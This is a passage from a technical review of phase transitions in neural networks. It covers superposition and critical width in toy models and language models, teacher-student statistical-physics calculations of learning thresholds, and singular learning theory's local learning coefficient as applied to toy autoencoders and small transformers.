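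The two groups stayed distinct only up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, the lengths varied continuously from the most common feature to the rarest, even in narrow networks. Strong enough inequality therefore removes the boundary between stored and dropped features.

They also tried a simple form of correlation, in which the number of active features varies more between inputs than it would if the features were independent. With a mean of 20 active features, they tested variances up to 200, compared with about 20 under independence. The transition still occurred, but at a larger critical width. They expect this result not to hold under extreme correlation, because features that are only active all together can share a single direction.

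This kind of correlation treats every pair of features alike, whereas the features of text form related groups. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, whose models formed clusters and rings, is closer to that case. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why features might share dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might share them because they rarely occur together and the network has too few dimensions to separate every feature. The days of the week might share them because the network needs to represent their order. Extra width should reduce the first kind of overlap, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the second. Counting overlaps in a language model therefore doesn't reveal how short of dimensions the model is.

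### Which side of the boundary are language models on?

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for an answer in how loss falls as models grow. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on features of unequal frequency and adjusted the training to produce either weak or strong superposition. Under weak superposition, the network stores only the most common features, and its loss comes from the rest. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^α with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 per cent. Under strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from overlaps between directions, so doubling the width halves it. This 1/m law held for a wide range of frequency distributions and failed only when the frequencies were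 very uneven (α above roughly 1.5), where the loss fell faster.

They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature, whose direction is its row in the model's output matrix. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. After they subtracted a constant for the unpredictability of language itself, the loss fell as m to the power −0.91 (±0.04). Token frequencies have an α close to 1, for which weak superposition would give hardly any improvement with width, so on this test the models are clearly in strong superposition.

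I would put much less weight on the overlaps than on the loss.

Random directions would also give 1/m, and some rows must overlap in a matrix with about 50,000 rows in a few thousand dimensions. The loss results have a separate problem, because the larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the loss due to limited depth may fall at a similar rate.

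Tokens are also an easy case. If only one token counts as active at a time, then Ē = 1 and n = 50,000, and the critical width is about 11. The formula is not meant for so small an Ē, but every language model is many times wider than that. The features inside a model are a harder case because many are active at once.

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimated the critical width for those internal features in Pythia-410M, a model with a width of 1,024. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into a long list of rarely active features. In a middle layer, they found 28,665 features (n), of which about 218 (Ē) were active at a time. The formula Ē ln(n/Ē) gives a critical width of 1,065, so the model would be very close to the boundary.

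This estimate depends heavily on the number of active features, Ē. Doubling Ē would raise the critical width to about 1,830, while doubling the total number of features with Ē fixed would raise it only to about 1,220. For an earlier layer, Sarkar and Deka give about 7,400 active features in their text but 235 in their table. The larger number would put the critical width above 10,000.

Sarkar and Deka also trained five narrower or equally wide models to imitate Pythia-410M, a procedure called distillation. The final loss fell steadily with width, from 1.32 at a width of 128 to 0.59 at 1,024, in the order the theory predicts. But under the theory, dropped features explain almost none of the remaining 0.59, and Sarkar and Deka account for it with a separate constant. No model was wider than the boundary at 1,065, so the experiment could not show a change of behaviour there. Broad properties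 such as "is French" or "is legal text" remained easy to read from the narrowest model, although by the formula it had lost 88 per cent of the features. Sarkar and Deka infer that the lost features are thousands of finer ones, which they did not test individually.

Even a good estimate of m* might not correspond to a sharp change. The two groups that Guo and colleagues describe begin to merge when α is around 1. If the frequencies of internal features resemble those of tokens, a language model that grows past its critical width may change gradually, with no clear border.

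### Mixture-of-experts models

Many current language models, including Qwen3 and Gemini, use a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each input to only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) redrew the small diagrams of Elhage and colleagues for autoencoders with up to three experts, one of them active at a time. The familiar sharp boundaries between regions appeared with a single expert but disappeared with two or three, and these experts tended to store features with less overlap.

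Extra capacity explains part of this. Chaudhari and colleagues kept the size of the active expert fixed, so a network with two features and two experts of width 1 has a dimension for each feature and gains little by dropping either. Their case with three features and two experts of width 1 is more informative, because the features outnumber the dimensions. They saw no clear boundary there either, but at sparsities between about 0.5 and 0.7, neighbouring cells showed different solutions in no obvious order. They suggest that the competing solutions have similar losses in this range. A first-order transition blurred by unlucky training runs could also produce this pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence for a continuous transition.

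The router may also affect these boundaries, because it determines which inputs each expert trains on. The sparsity and importance on the axes therefore no longer describe the data that any one expert receives. Nobody has shown whether the partial-to-full transition still occurs in a mixture of experts with thousands of features.

### Clean neurons and crowded layers

Superposition became popular partly as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A famous one in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the model's late layers were hard to interpret because of faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools, and not because of superposition. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99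 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view a month later. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) summarises the first part's findings that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once and that facts are spread over many neurons in an interpretable way.

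These findings weaken the case for superposition among neurons, but polysemantic neurons were never good evidence for superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network can store features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Every neuron then responds to several features, even though the features don't interfere with each other. They therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions, not neurons.

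Neurons that each respond to a single feature don't rule out superposition either, because the features may overlap in the residual stream, the list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. The width of this stream is the most natural counterpart to the width m in the toy model. Each neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. A typical design has about four neurons per layer for every dimension of the stream, so a model with 24 layers has about 96 neurons per dimension, and their vectors can't all be perpendicular. Whether the overlaps cause errors depends on how many neurons are active together.

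Researchers now have some measurements of that number. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matters for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring the share of neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the number needed per token also rose.

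The critical width m* depends more on the number of features active at once than on the share, because it grows almost in proportion to Ē. Neurons are only a rough stand-in for the toy model's features, and these counts cover all layers together. Still, if the number of features active at once grows with the model, a larger model may be no further past the boundary than a smaller one.

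## How does statistical physics compute where a transition falls?

The toy networks of the last two sections had as much training data as they needed. Their diagrams show how a network divides its dimensions among features, but not how many examples it needs to find those features. Physicists study that question by training a student network on data generated by a teacher network. Because they choose the teacher, they know which features the student should find.

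### A teacher, a student and their overlap

In one of the simplest versions, the teacher is a single neuron with N weights, each either +1 or −1. It multiplies N random inputs by its weights and outputs the sign of the sum. The student has the same form and is trained on αN examples, so the control parameter α is the number of examples per weight.

The order parameter is the overlap R, the average over all N positions of the student's weight times the teacher's. It is 1 if the two networks are identical and 0 if they agree on half their weights. The overlap determines how well the student does on new examples. The two sets of weights are vectors separated by an angle of arccos R, so the two networks give different answers to a random input with probability arccos(R)/π.

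There are 2ᴺ possible students, but the calculation only needs to know how many there are at each overlap and what share of them fits the data. About exp(N·c(R)) students have overlap R, where

c(R) = −((1 + R)/2) ln((1 + R)/2) − ((1 − R)/2) ln((1 − R)/2)

Each example rules out the students that get it wrong. After αN examples, the expected number left at overlap R is about exp(N·g(R)), with

g(R) = c(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)

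The free energy per weight is −g(R), so it is lowest at the overlap with the most surviving students. When N is large, almost all the survivors have that overlap. The first term favours low overlaps, because there are many more poor students than good ones. The second favours high overlaps, and does so more strongly as the amount of data grows. Singular learning theory, which compares solutions by the volume of good weights around them, relies on a similar trade-off.

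| Overlap R | Correct on new examples | g at α = 1 | g at α = 1.3 | g at α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.000 | −0.208 | −0.416 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.157 | 0.035 | −0.086 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.131 | 0.043 | −0.044 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.096 | 0.027 | −0.042 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.010 | −0.022 | −0.054 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At α = 1, or one example per weight, most survivors have an overlap R of about 0.5. At α = 1.3, g peaks near R = 0.7. At α = 1.6, g is negative for every R below 1, so the expected number of imperfect survivors goes to zero as N grows, and only an exact copy of the teacher remains. The height of the peak falls to zero at α = 1.448, where the overlap that maximizes g jumps from about 0.7 to 1. This transition is first-order because the maximum of g switches between two separate peaks.

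At α = 1.3, many students survive at R = 0.7 and one survives at R = 1, but hardly any survive in between, as the row for R = 0.95 shows. A search that changes a few weights at a time and keeps fitting every example therefore has no path from the imperfect students to the perfect one.

### What the replica method adds

The figure of 1.448 is too high because the calculation averages the number of survivors over all possible datasets, and a few unusual datasets can dominate that average. Suppose one dataset in a thousand leaves a million students and the others leave none. The average is a thousand, but a typical dataset leaves none. Averaging the logarithm of the number gives the typical case. Györgyi and, independently, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby did this in 1990 and found a critical ratio of about 1.245. A student with 1,000 weights therefore needs about 1,245 examples, and the simpler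 calculation overestimates this by about 200.

The average of a logarithm is hard to compute directly. If Z is the number of survivors, the replica method uses the identity

average of ln Z = limit, as ν → 0, of (1/ν) ln(average of Z^ν)

When ν is a whole number, Z^ν counts the ways of choosing ν students, called replicas, that all fit the same dataset. Averaging over datasets leaves a formula that contains only the overlaps between the replicas and their overlaps with the teacher. Physicists find the overlaps that dominate this formula, then treat ν as a continuous variable and let it shrink to zero. This last step has no general mathematical justification, although it has a long record of giving correct answers.

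The calculation usually also assumes replica symmetry, which means that any two replicas have the same overlap. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, justify this for a student that is given the teacher's architecture, weight distribution and noise level, but not its weights. Once the data are fixed, the teacher is statistically like another student, so two students resemble each other exactly as much as either resembles the teacher. The justification fails if the student's architecture or assumed noise level is wrong.

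### Networks as wide as their inputs

A single neuron can learn only one feature. For decades, physicists could solve networks with a few hidden neurons, or extremely wide ones whose features barely change in training, but not networks in between. Barbier and colleagues study a teacher network with d inputs and γd hidden neurons, where γ stays fixed as d grows. It has γd² weights between the inputs and the hidden layer, so the number of training examples, αd², must also grow as d². For instance, with d = 200 and γ = 0.5, there are 100 hidden neurons and 20,000 of these weights, and α = 1 means 40,000 examples.

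The form of the teacher's output explains why there is a transition. The output can be written as a sum of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher terms in the inputs. For d = 200, the linear part has 200 coefficients, the quadratic part about 20,000 and the cubic part about 1.35 million. A dataset of order d² is enough to learn the linear part perfectly and the quadratic part to some extent, but it is far too small to learn the cubic coefficients one by one, so they act as noise for the student. But all the coefficients come from the teacher's same 20,000 weights, so a student that recovers the weights also gets the cubic and higher terms without having to learn them separately.

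With little data, the student learns the best quadratic approximation of the teacher, without matching any particular neuron. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase because the error doesn't depend on the distribution of the teacher's weights, whether they are all ±1 or follow a bell curve. With more data, the student specialises, meaning that its individual neurons begin to align with individual teacher neurons. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) places the border at the smallest α where the specialised solution has at least as high a free entropy (the free energy with its sign reversed) as the universal one. The two free-entropy curves cross there, as the loss curves did in the two-feature diagram.

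The activation function determines how the transition appears in the error. The tanh function has no quadratic part, so the error stays flat as data is added and then drops suddenly when the student specialises. With a ReLU, the student can learn the quadratic part first, and the error falls throughout. A purely quadratic network with Gaussian weights never specialises, because certain rotations of its weights leave its output unchanged, and the rotated versions cannot be distinguished with any amount of data.

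### One neuron at a time, or all together

Each hidden neuron affects the output through a readout weight. In Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, the student first learns the neurons with the largest readout weights, because they affect the data most. If the readout weights take two sizes, there are two transitions. If they vary continuously, there are infinitely many small transitions in the infinite limit, and a graph of the error may show no single jump. If they are all equal, nearly all the neurons specialise together. Readout weights thus act much like importance in the toy models, where unequal features also entered the representation one after another.

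In Barbier and colleagues' theory of networks with two hidden layers, the second layer's overlap can rise above zero only once the first layer's has. The transition is smooth, with the first layer clearly leading, when the readout weights are drawn from a bell curve, but abrupt when they are equal. The type of transition thus depends on how evenly the teacher weights its neurons, which nobody could control in a natural dataset.

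The theory was checked with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weights at random from those compatible with the data. For single-hidden-layer networks with 200 inputs, the errors and overlaps closely followed the predicted curves. These runs started from the teacher's weights, so they confirm that the specialised solution exists and has the predicted error, but they don't show that a student could find it unaided.

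Besides assuming replica symmetry, the theory approximates the outputs of teacher and student on a new input as following a joint bell curve, which held closely in simulations. It also assumes that each student neuron aligns with at most one teacher neuron. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the single-hidden-layer formula is exact when the activation has no quadratic part, but are unsure about other activations. For the purely quadratic network, where a rigorous result exists, their equations wrongly favour specialisation when the hidden layer is narrower than the input. The error in the free entropy is at most about 1 per cent and may be purely numerical, but even an error that small can misplace the border when two solutions have almost the same free entropy.

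### Enough data, but not enough time

From a random start, however, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo quickly reached the error of the universal solution in the experiments with equal or two-sized readout weights, then stopped improving, even though the specialised solution was better. It eventually escaped, but only after a time that grew exponentially with d. Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, also got stuck on a plateau. For students with ±1 weights, a simpler sampling method never found the specialised solution unless it started from the teacher.

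Physicists and computer scientists call this a statistical-computational gap, meaning that the data contain enough information to identify the answer but no known fast algorithm can find it. This can happen when the best solution is cut off from nearly all the others, as the table for the single neuron shows. The evidence here comes from a handful of algorithms, so it doesn't prove that a fast one is impossible. The tests with bell-curve readout weights were inconclusive.

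Making the student larger reduced its error but did not make it specialise. With a ReLU, Adam plateaued at twice the error of the universal solution. The theory predicts this error for a single network drawn at random from the universal phase, whereas an average over many such networks would reach the universal error itself. A student with 500 hidden neurons, learning from a teacher with 100, reached 1.2 times the universal error, about the same as an average of five such networks.

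### How a signal separates from noise

The replica calculation compares solutions without following the training that leads to them. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) uses the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition, a 2005 result about random matrices, to find how much data gradient descent itself needs.

Suppose every data point is a list of d independent random numbers with variance 1. The eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix are the variances along the data's main axes. With unlimited data they would all be 1, but with only δd data points, chance spreads them between (1 − 1/√δ)² and (1 + 1/√δ)². For δ = 4 the range is 0.25 to 2.25, so some directions look nine times as variable as others even though the true variance is the same in every direction.

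Now give one direction a real excess variance θ, so that its true variance is 1 + θ. As long as θ is below 1/√δ, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise and its axis says nothing about the special direction. Above that value, one eigenvalue separates from the rest, at

λ = (1 + θ)(1 + 1/(δθ))

and the squared overlap between its axis and the true direction is

(1 − 1/(δθ²)) / (1 + 1/(δθ))

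For δ = 4, the critical strength is θ = 0.5, where the eigenvalue λ is 2.25 and the overlap is zero. At θ = 1, λ is 2.5 and the squared overlap is 0.6. The transition is continuous, since the overlap grows from zero. The same formula gives the critical amount of data for a given signal, δ = 1/θ², so a signal half as strong needs four times as many data points.

### The threshold for gradient descent

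Montanari and Wang's main example is phase retrieval, where the answer y is the square of z, the component of the input along one hidden direction. Squaring removes the sign of z, so z averages to zero for any given y, and the gradient at a random start contains almost no information about the hidden direction. They prove that, if the input dimension is large enough, the network's weights are still nearly perpendicular to the hidden direction after any fixed number of training steps. During those steps, the network partly overfits its training examples.

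The information is in the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and a negative eigenvalue marks a direction in which the loss curves downwards. For a single neuron, the Hessian is

H = average over the training examples of gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

where xᵢ is an input. This is a covariance matrix in which example i has a weight gᵢ, which depends on the right answer and on the network's current output. Most of its eigenvalues form a band of noise. With enough examples per input dimension, one negative eigenvalue separates from the band, and its axis points partly along the hidden direction. Gradient descent can then slide down that direction and learn it.

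For one neuron with the GeLU activation, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension. Montanari and Wang trained such neurons with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs, 60 times for each combination of input size and amount of data. The success rate rose from nearly zero to nearly one around the predicted value. For another activation, shaped like an upside-down bell, the predicted threshold is 3.6, and the experimental results matched it too.

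An optimal spectral method, which estimates the hidden direction from a matrix of the same form, needs only 0.5 examples per dimension, and no method can succeed with less. Between 0.5 and 6 examples per dimension, a fast algorithm can therefore find the direction, but the GeLU neuron doesn't find it from a random start. This gap differs from the one in Barbier and colleagues' networks, where no fast algorithm is known. The optimal method uses weights gᵢ chosen to make the signal stand out, while in gradient descent the loss and activation determine the weights. Starting the neuron from the spectral method's estimate cut the data it needed about fivefold.

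Early training raises the threshold calculated from the Hessian. For the GeLU neuron, it is about 4.35 at the random start, 5.85 after ten steps and roughly 6.05 in the long run. In networks of moderate size, the hidden direction may therefore emerge with a little less data than the final threshold suggests.

Just above the threshold, the result looks like grokking. With 5,000 inputs and 10 examples per dimension, the test loss fell about 300 steps after the training loss. With 15 examples per dimension the delay was about 100 steps, and with 50 the gap between the two losses was negligible. With 5 examples per dimension, which is below the threshold, the neuron never learned the direction. The delay grows near the threshold because the separated eigenvalue is close to the noise, so the slope that training follows is weak. Rubin and colleagues had already linked grokking to a first-order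 transition, using a different calculation.

Montanari and Wang prove that the Hessian changes after a fixed number of steps, as the dimension goes to infinity. But escaping from the plateau takes a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the dimension. The link between the Hessian and eventual success is therefore a hypothesis, though the experiments support it well.

### A cascade during training

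A similar separation of signals can happen repeatedly within one training run. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network that learns to generate data, with visible units for the data and hidden units that capture patterns among them. In *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of energy-based models*, Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024) tracked the main patterns in the weights of these machines during training. The machines first learned the average of the data, then its main directions of variation one after another, each through its own transition.

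The simplest case has one hidden unit, with bell-curve noise, and many visible units that are each +1 or −1. Let w be the strength of a single pattern in the weights, and M the average agreement between the generated data and that pattern. Then

M = tanh(w²M)

For w up to 1, the only solution is M = 0, and the machine produces noise. The agreement is 0.51 at w = 1.05 and 0.83 at w = 1.2. The same equation describes a magnet that becomes magnetised as it cools, and the transition is continuous. Although training raises w smoothly, the machine's output changes abruptly in character when w passes 1.

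The cascade is better defined than most sudden changes during training because the machine always has an exact equilibrium distribution, with the weights as its control parameters. Bachtis and colleagues also trained machines on datasets of increasing dimension and found that the transitions became sharper, as Zhao's test requires.

More data can produce a similar sequence. In the 2024/2025 doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, Thériault studied restricted Boltzmann machines that learn from a teacher machine. When the teacher's patterns were correlated, the student passed through several regimes as the number of examples grew, learning the patterns in increasing detail. A student with more hidden units than it needed used only some of them to match the teacher.

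### What each calculation assumes

| Calculation | Inputs | Source of the answers | What grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron with ±1 weights | independent and random | a teacher of the same form | weights and examples, in a fixed ratio |
| Barbier and colleagues, wide networks | mainly bell-curve noise | a random teacher of known form | inputs, neurons and the square root of the number of examples, in fixed ratios |
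| Montanari and Wang, gradient descent | bell-curve noise, equal in all directions | a known function of a few hidden directions | inputs and examples, in a fixed ratio |
| Bachtis and colleagues, cascade | simple invented patterns in the theory, real datasets in the experiments | no separate teacher | the dimension of the data |

Random inputs may be the easiest of these assumptions to relax. Barbier and colleagues instead used images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels and labeled by a random teacher with a tanh activation. A version of the theory that uses only the covariance of the images predicted the error well, except when there was little data. A few unusually strong directions in the images probably caused that mismatch. Structured inputs are still an open problem for activations with a quadratic part, such as the ReLU.

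The known teacher is much harder to replace. The teacher generated the labels for the real digits, and the calculation required knowing how. Nobody can write down such a rule for ordinary text. Montanari and Wang's threshold has the same limitation. Running gradient descent doesn't require knowing the target function, but calculating in advance how much data it needs does. They also fix the output weights and train only the first layer, and their theory covers either a single neuron or a very large number of neurons, but nothing in between.

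## Does training reach the solution that the theory calls best?

Training does not always reach the theory's best solution, even in a network with six features and two dimensions. Chen and colleagues calculated which arrangement of the features is most probable for a given amount of training data, and found that gradient descent sometimes stopped at other arrangements. Their calculation uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weights give the same output.

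### The price of complexity

Suppose that every setting of the weights starts with some probability, and that the training data then raise the probability of the settings that fit. The result is called the Bayesian posterior. A solution, in this view, is a whole region of similar weights. It can gain probability by having a low loss or by having many neighbours that are almost as good. Singular learning theory combines the two in the free energy of a solution:

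F ≈ N·L + λ log N

Here N is the number of training examples, L is the loss per example, and λ is the local learning coefficient. The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

The coefficient λ measures how fast the volume of nearly equally good weights shrinks as the allowed difference in loss, ε, decreases. This volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so making ε ten times smaller divides it by 10^λ. If the loss rises as the square of the distance from the solution in every direction, λ is d/2, where d is the number of weights. Each weight that can change freely without affecting the loss lowers λ by 1/2. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that it leaves many weights unconstrained.

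The logarithm in the formula comes from the same volume. With N examples, weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/N fit the data almost equally well, so the solution occupies a volume of about N^(−λ). Multiplying this volume by e^(−NL), which measures the fit to the data, and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

More data favours a more complex and more accurate solution because the loss term grows in proportion to N, while the complexity term grows only as log N. For example, solution B might have a loss 0.001 lower than solution A's but a λ higher by 2.

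| Examples (N) | B's gain from lower loss (0.001 × N) | B's penalty for complexity (2 log N) | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 13.8 | A |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 18.4 | A |
| 19,800 | 19.8 | 19.8 | equal |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 23.0 | B |

The free energies cross near N = 19,800, so the transition is first-order, with the amount of data as its control parameter. *Patterning* (2026) notes that when two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant for each solution, and these can matter when N is small.

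### Pentagon or hexagon

Chen and colleagues applied this to the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues in the limit of high sparsity, where each input has exactly one active feature. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero and gradient descent can stall. For six features in two dimensions they listed 18 families of critical points, most of them squares with different biases. They derived the exact λ for three of the others:

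| Arrangement | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with zero output for the sixth feature | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, with the sixth feature's average as its output | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Counting free weights explains these values of λ. The network has 18 weights, three for each of the six features (two for its direction and one for its bias). The hexagon can rotate freely but is otherwise fixed, so λ = 17/2. The first pentagon can also rotate, and the sixth feature's three weights can vary as long as its bias stays negative enough to keep the output at zero, so λ = 14/2.

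The two main terms of the free energy predict a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included a constant, because their prior favours small weights and the hexagon needs larger ones. This moved the prediction to 601. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, the hexagon became dominant at between 600 and 700 examples. This agrees well with the second prediction, but the agreement depends on their assumption about the constant.

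### Jumps during gradient descent

They trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples. The hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon with that many examples, according to their formula, but they never saw a run jump from the pentagon to the hexagon.

Fewer than ten of the 30 runs that started near a square made a jump. In those runs, the loss stayed on a plateau that matched one of the listed critical points, then dropped to the level of another, for instance from a square to a pentagon. Another 400 runs that started from posterior samples for N = 100 had plateaus at the same levels. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated λ, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

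They suggest that the jump to the hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any given step, or that a high barrier may block it. This problem is milder than the statistical-computational gap in the wide teacher–student networks, because here the posterior sampler found the better solution from random starting points.

Chen and colleagues propose that whenever training jumps from one solution to another (a dynamical transition), there is some number of examples at which the posterior switches between the same two solutions (a Bayesian transition). They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. A switch in the posterior need not have a matching jump in training, as the hexagon shows. For one of the jumps from a square to a pentagon, the calculated switch is at about 380 examples. For two jumps between squares, the analysis was inconclusive because the switch would occur at so few examples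 that the formula is unreliable.

The hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy, because the Bayesian switch can happen at any N, regardless of how much data the network trained on. Ignoring the constants, the two free energies must cross at some N if the loss falls and λ rises. Training usually lowers the loss, so the main test is whether λ rises. A jump to a solution with lower loss and lower λ would count against the hypothesis, because that solution would normally have the higher posterior probability at every N.

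*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) offers a reason why SGD and the posterior might partly agree. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material and derives that SGD settles into a modified posterior, with more weight on the regions SGD can reach. The result applies within a region where λ is nearly constant, so it can't be used to predict whether a network will get from a pentagon to a hexagon.

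Training and theory can also agree well. In the copying task of Lavie and colleagues, both Bayesian sampling and training with Adam showed the predicted transition as the amount of data varied, although the comparison excluded runs that got stuck at worse solutions.

### Lower sparsity and dead features

Neubauer and Assis extended the experiment to lower sparsity in an informal project that they describe as incomplete. They trained 4,000 networks, again with six features in two dimensions, but each feature was either on or off. For each sparsity, 200 runs started from a hexagon and 200 from a random square.

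As sparsity S fell, the best shape changed from a hexagon (about 0.96 and above) to an irregular pentagon (0.94) and then to a square (0.81). At 0.89, the losses of pentagons and squares varied more within each shape than between the two.

Networks that started from a random square rarely found the hexagon, even where it was best. They often had one or more dead features, with a short direction vector and a large negative bias. The ReLU then outputs zero for every input, so no gradient passes through it to revive the feature. Neubauer and Assis think dead features are the main reason these runs ended with a higher average loss. A phase diagram that averaged such runs would show features as "not represented" at sparsities where the best solution stores all six.

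Lower losses still tended to go with higher estimates of λ. Neubauer and Assis warn readers to compare these estimates only at the same sparsity and to ignore their absolute values.

### Unfinished training can look like a phase

Elhage and colleagues had already seen stepwise learning in their toy networks. In one network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, the dimensionality of some features jumped between values during training, and the loss dropped at the same moments. In another, with six features in three dimensions, the feature directions rearranged in distinct steps, each visible in the loss curve, and runs could take different routes to the final octahedron. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such small jumps.

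For a variant with a ReLU on the hidden layer, each picture shows only the network with the lowest loss out of 1,000 trained. Such pictures show what a network can do, but a typical training run may reach a different solution.

A network can also miss the best solution because training stops too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the superposition diagram with 20 dimensions and included a control with 20 features, so no feature needed to share a dimension. Yet after 1,500 training steps, about 8 per cent of the features at S = 0.95 and 82 per cent at S = 0.99 appeared to be in superposition. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero.

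A network learns rare features slowly because they seldom contribute to the gradient. At S = 0.99, a feature is active in 1 per cent of inputs, so 1,500 steps give it about as many active examples as 15 steps would if it were always active. Random starting directions also overlap. For 20 random directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, the average dimensionality is about 0.51, almost the same as for an antipodal pair. An undertrained network can therefore look like one that has learned to make features share dimensions.

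The rest of Bal's diagram is less reliable. Unlike the formula of Elhage and colleagues, Bal's formula for dimensionality doesn't scale the feature's own direction to length 1, so a dropped feature can count as having a whole dimension. At zero sparsity, the diagram gives all 160 features their own dimension in a network that has only 20 dimensions. The control still holds, because its near-zero loss confirms that longer training solved the problem.

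Guo and colleagues trained one of their networks with 10,000 features for longer to check whether it had converged. The loss levelled off within 20,000 steps, and continuing to 50,000 changed nothing. This rules out slow convergence as the explanation, but the network could still be permanently stuck at a worse solution.

### Stages in small language models

The best solution is unknown for a language model, but researchers can still estimate λ at each checkpoint and look for changes. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this for a two-layer model with about 3 million weights. They smoothed the curve of λ over training and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, which gave five stages:

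| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | it learned which tokens commonly follow one another |
| 900–6,500 | it learned common longer sequences and began to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | attention heads that look at the preceding token began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads formed |
| after 17,000 | no clear change found |

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Training runs with other seeds went through similar stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study, leaves the last stage unexplained.

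With this method, researchers have the advantage of not needing to know in advance what the model will learn. In a second, smaller model that learned linear regression from examples in its input, λ revealed boundaries that standard measures of the loss's curvature did not. But Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages first and then looked for changes that matched, which makes a match easier to find. They present the two models as case studies and don't claim that changes in λ cause changes in behaviour. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also describe the evidence for this use of λ as largely retrospective.

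The estimated λ fell in the language model's third stage and over two long stages in the regression model, even as the regression model's performance on typical inputs kept improving. During those two stages, many weights in the regression model's last normalisation layer went to zero, which left its output insensitive to other weights. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which applies the measure to single attention heads, also reports that it usually, but not always, rises during stages in simple language models. The falls are hard to reconcile with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, although it is unclear whether a gradual stage counts as a jump between two solutions. Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories of network development don't account for the falls.

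### How reliable are the estimates?

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. The usual estimator starts from a checkpoint and takes a random walk through nearby weights, guided by noisy gradients and a pull back towards the checkpoint. It measures how far the average loss along the walk exceeds the loss at the checkpoint. A small excess means many nearby weights are almost as good, so the estimate of λ is low.

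The theory defines λ only at a local minimum, but most checkpoints come from the middle of training. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some squares, although the true λ cannot be negative. The estimates were still in the right order. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimate for the same trained model changed steadily with the strength of the pull. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings.

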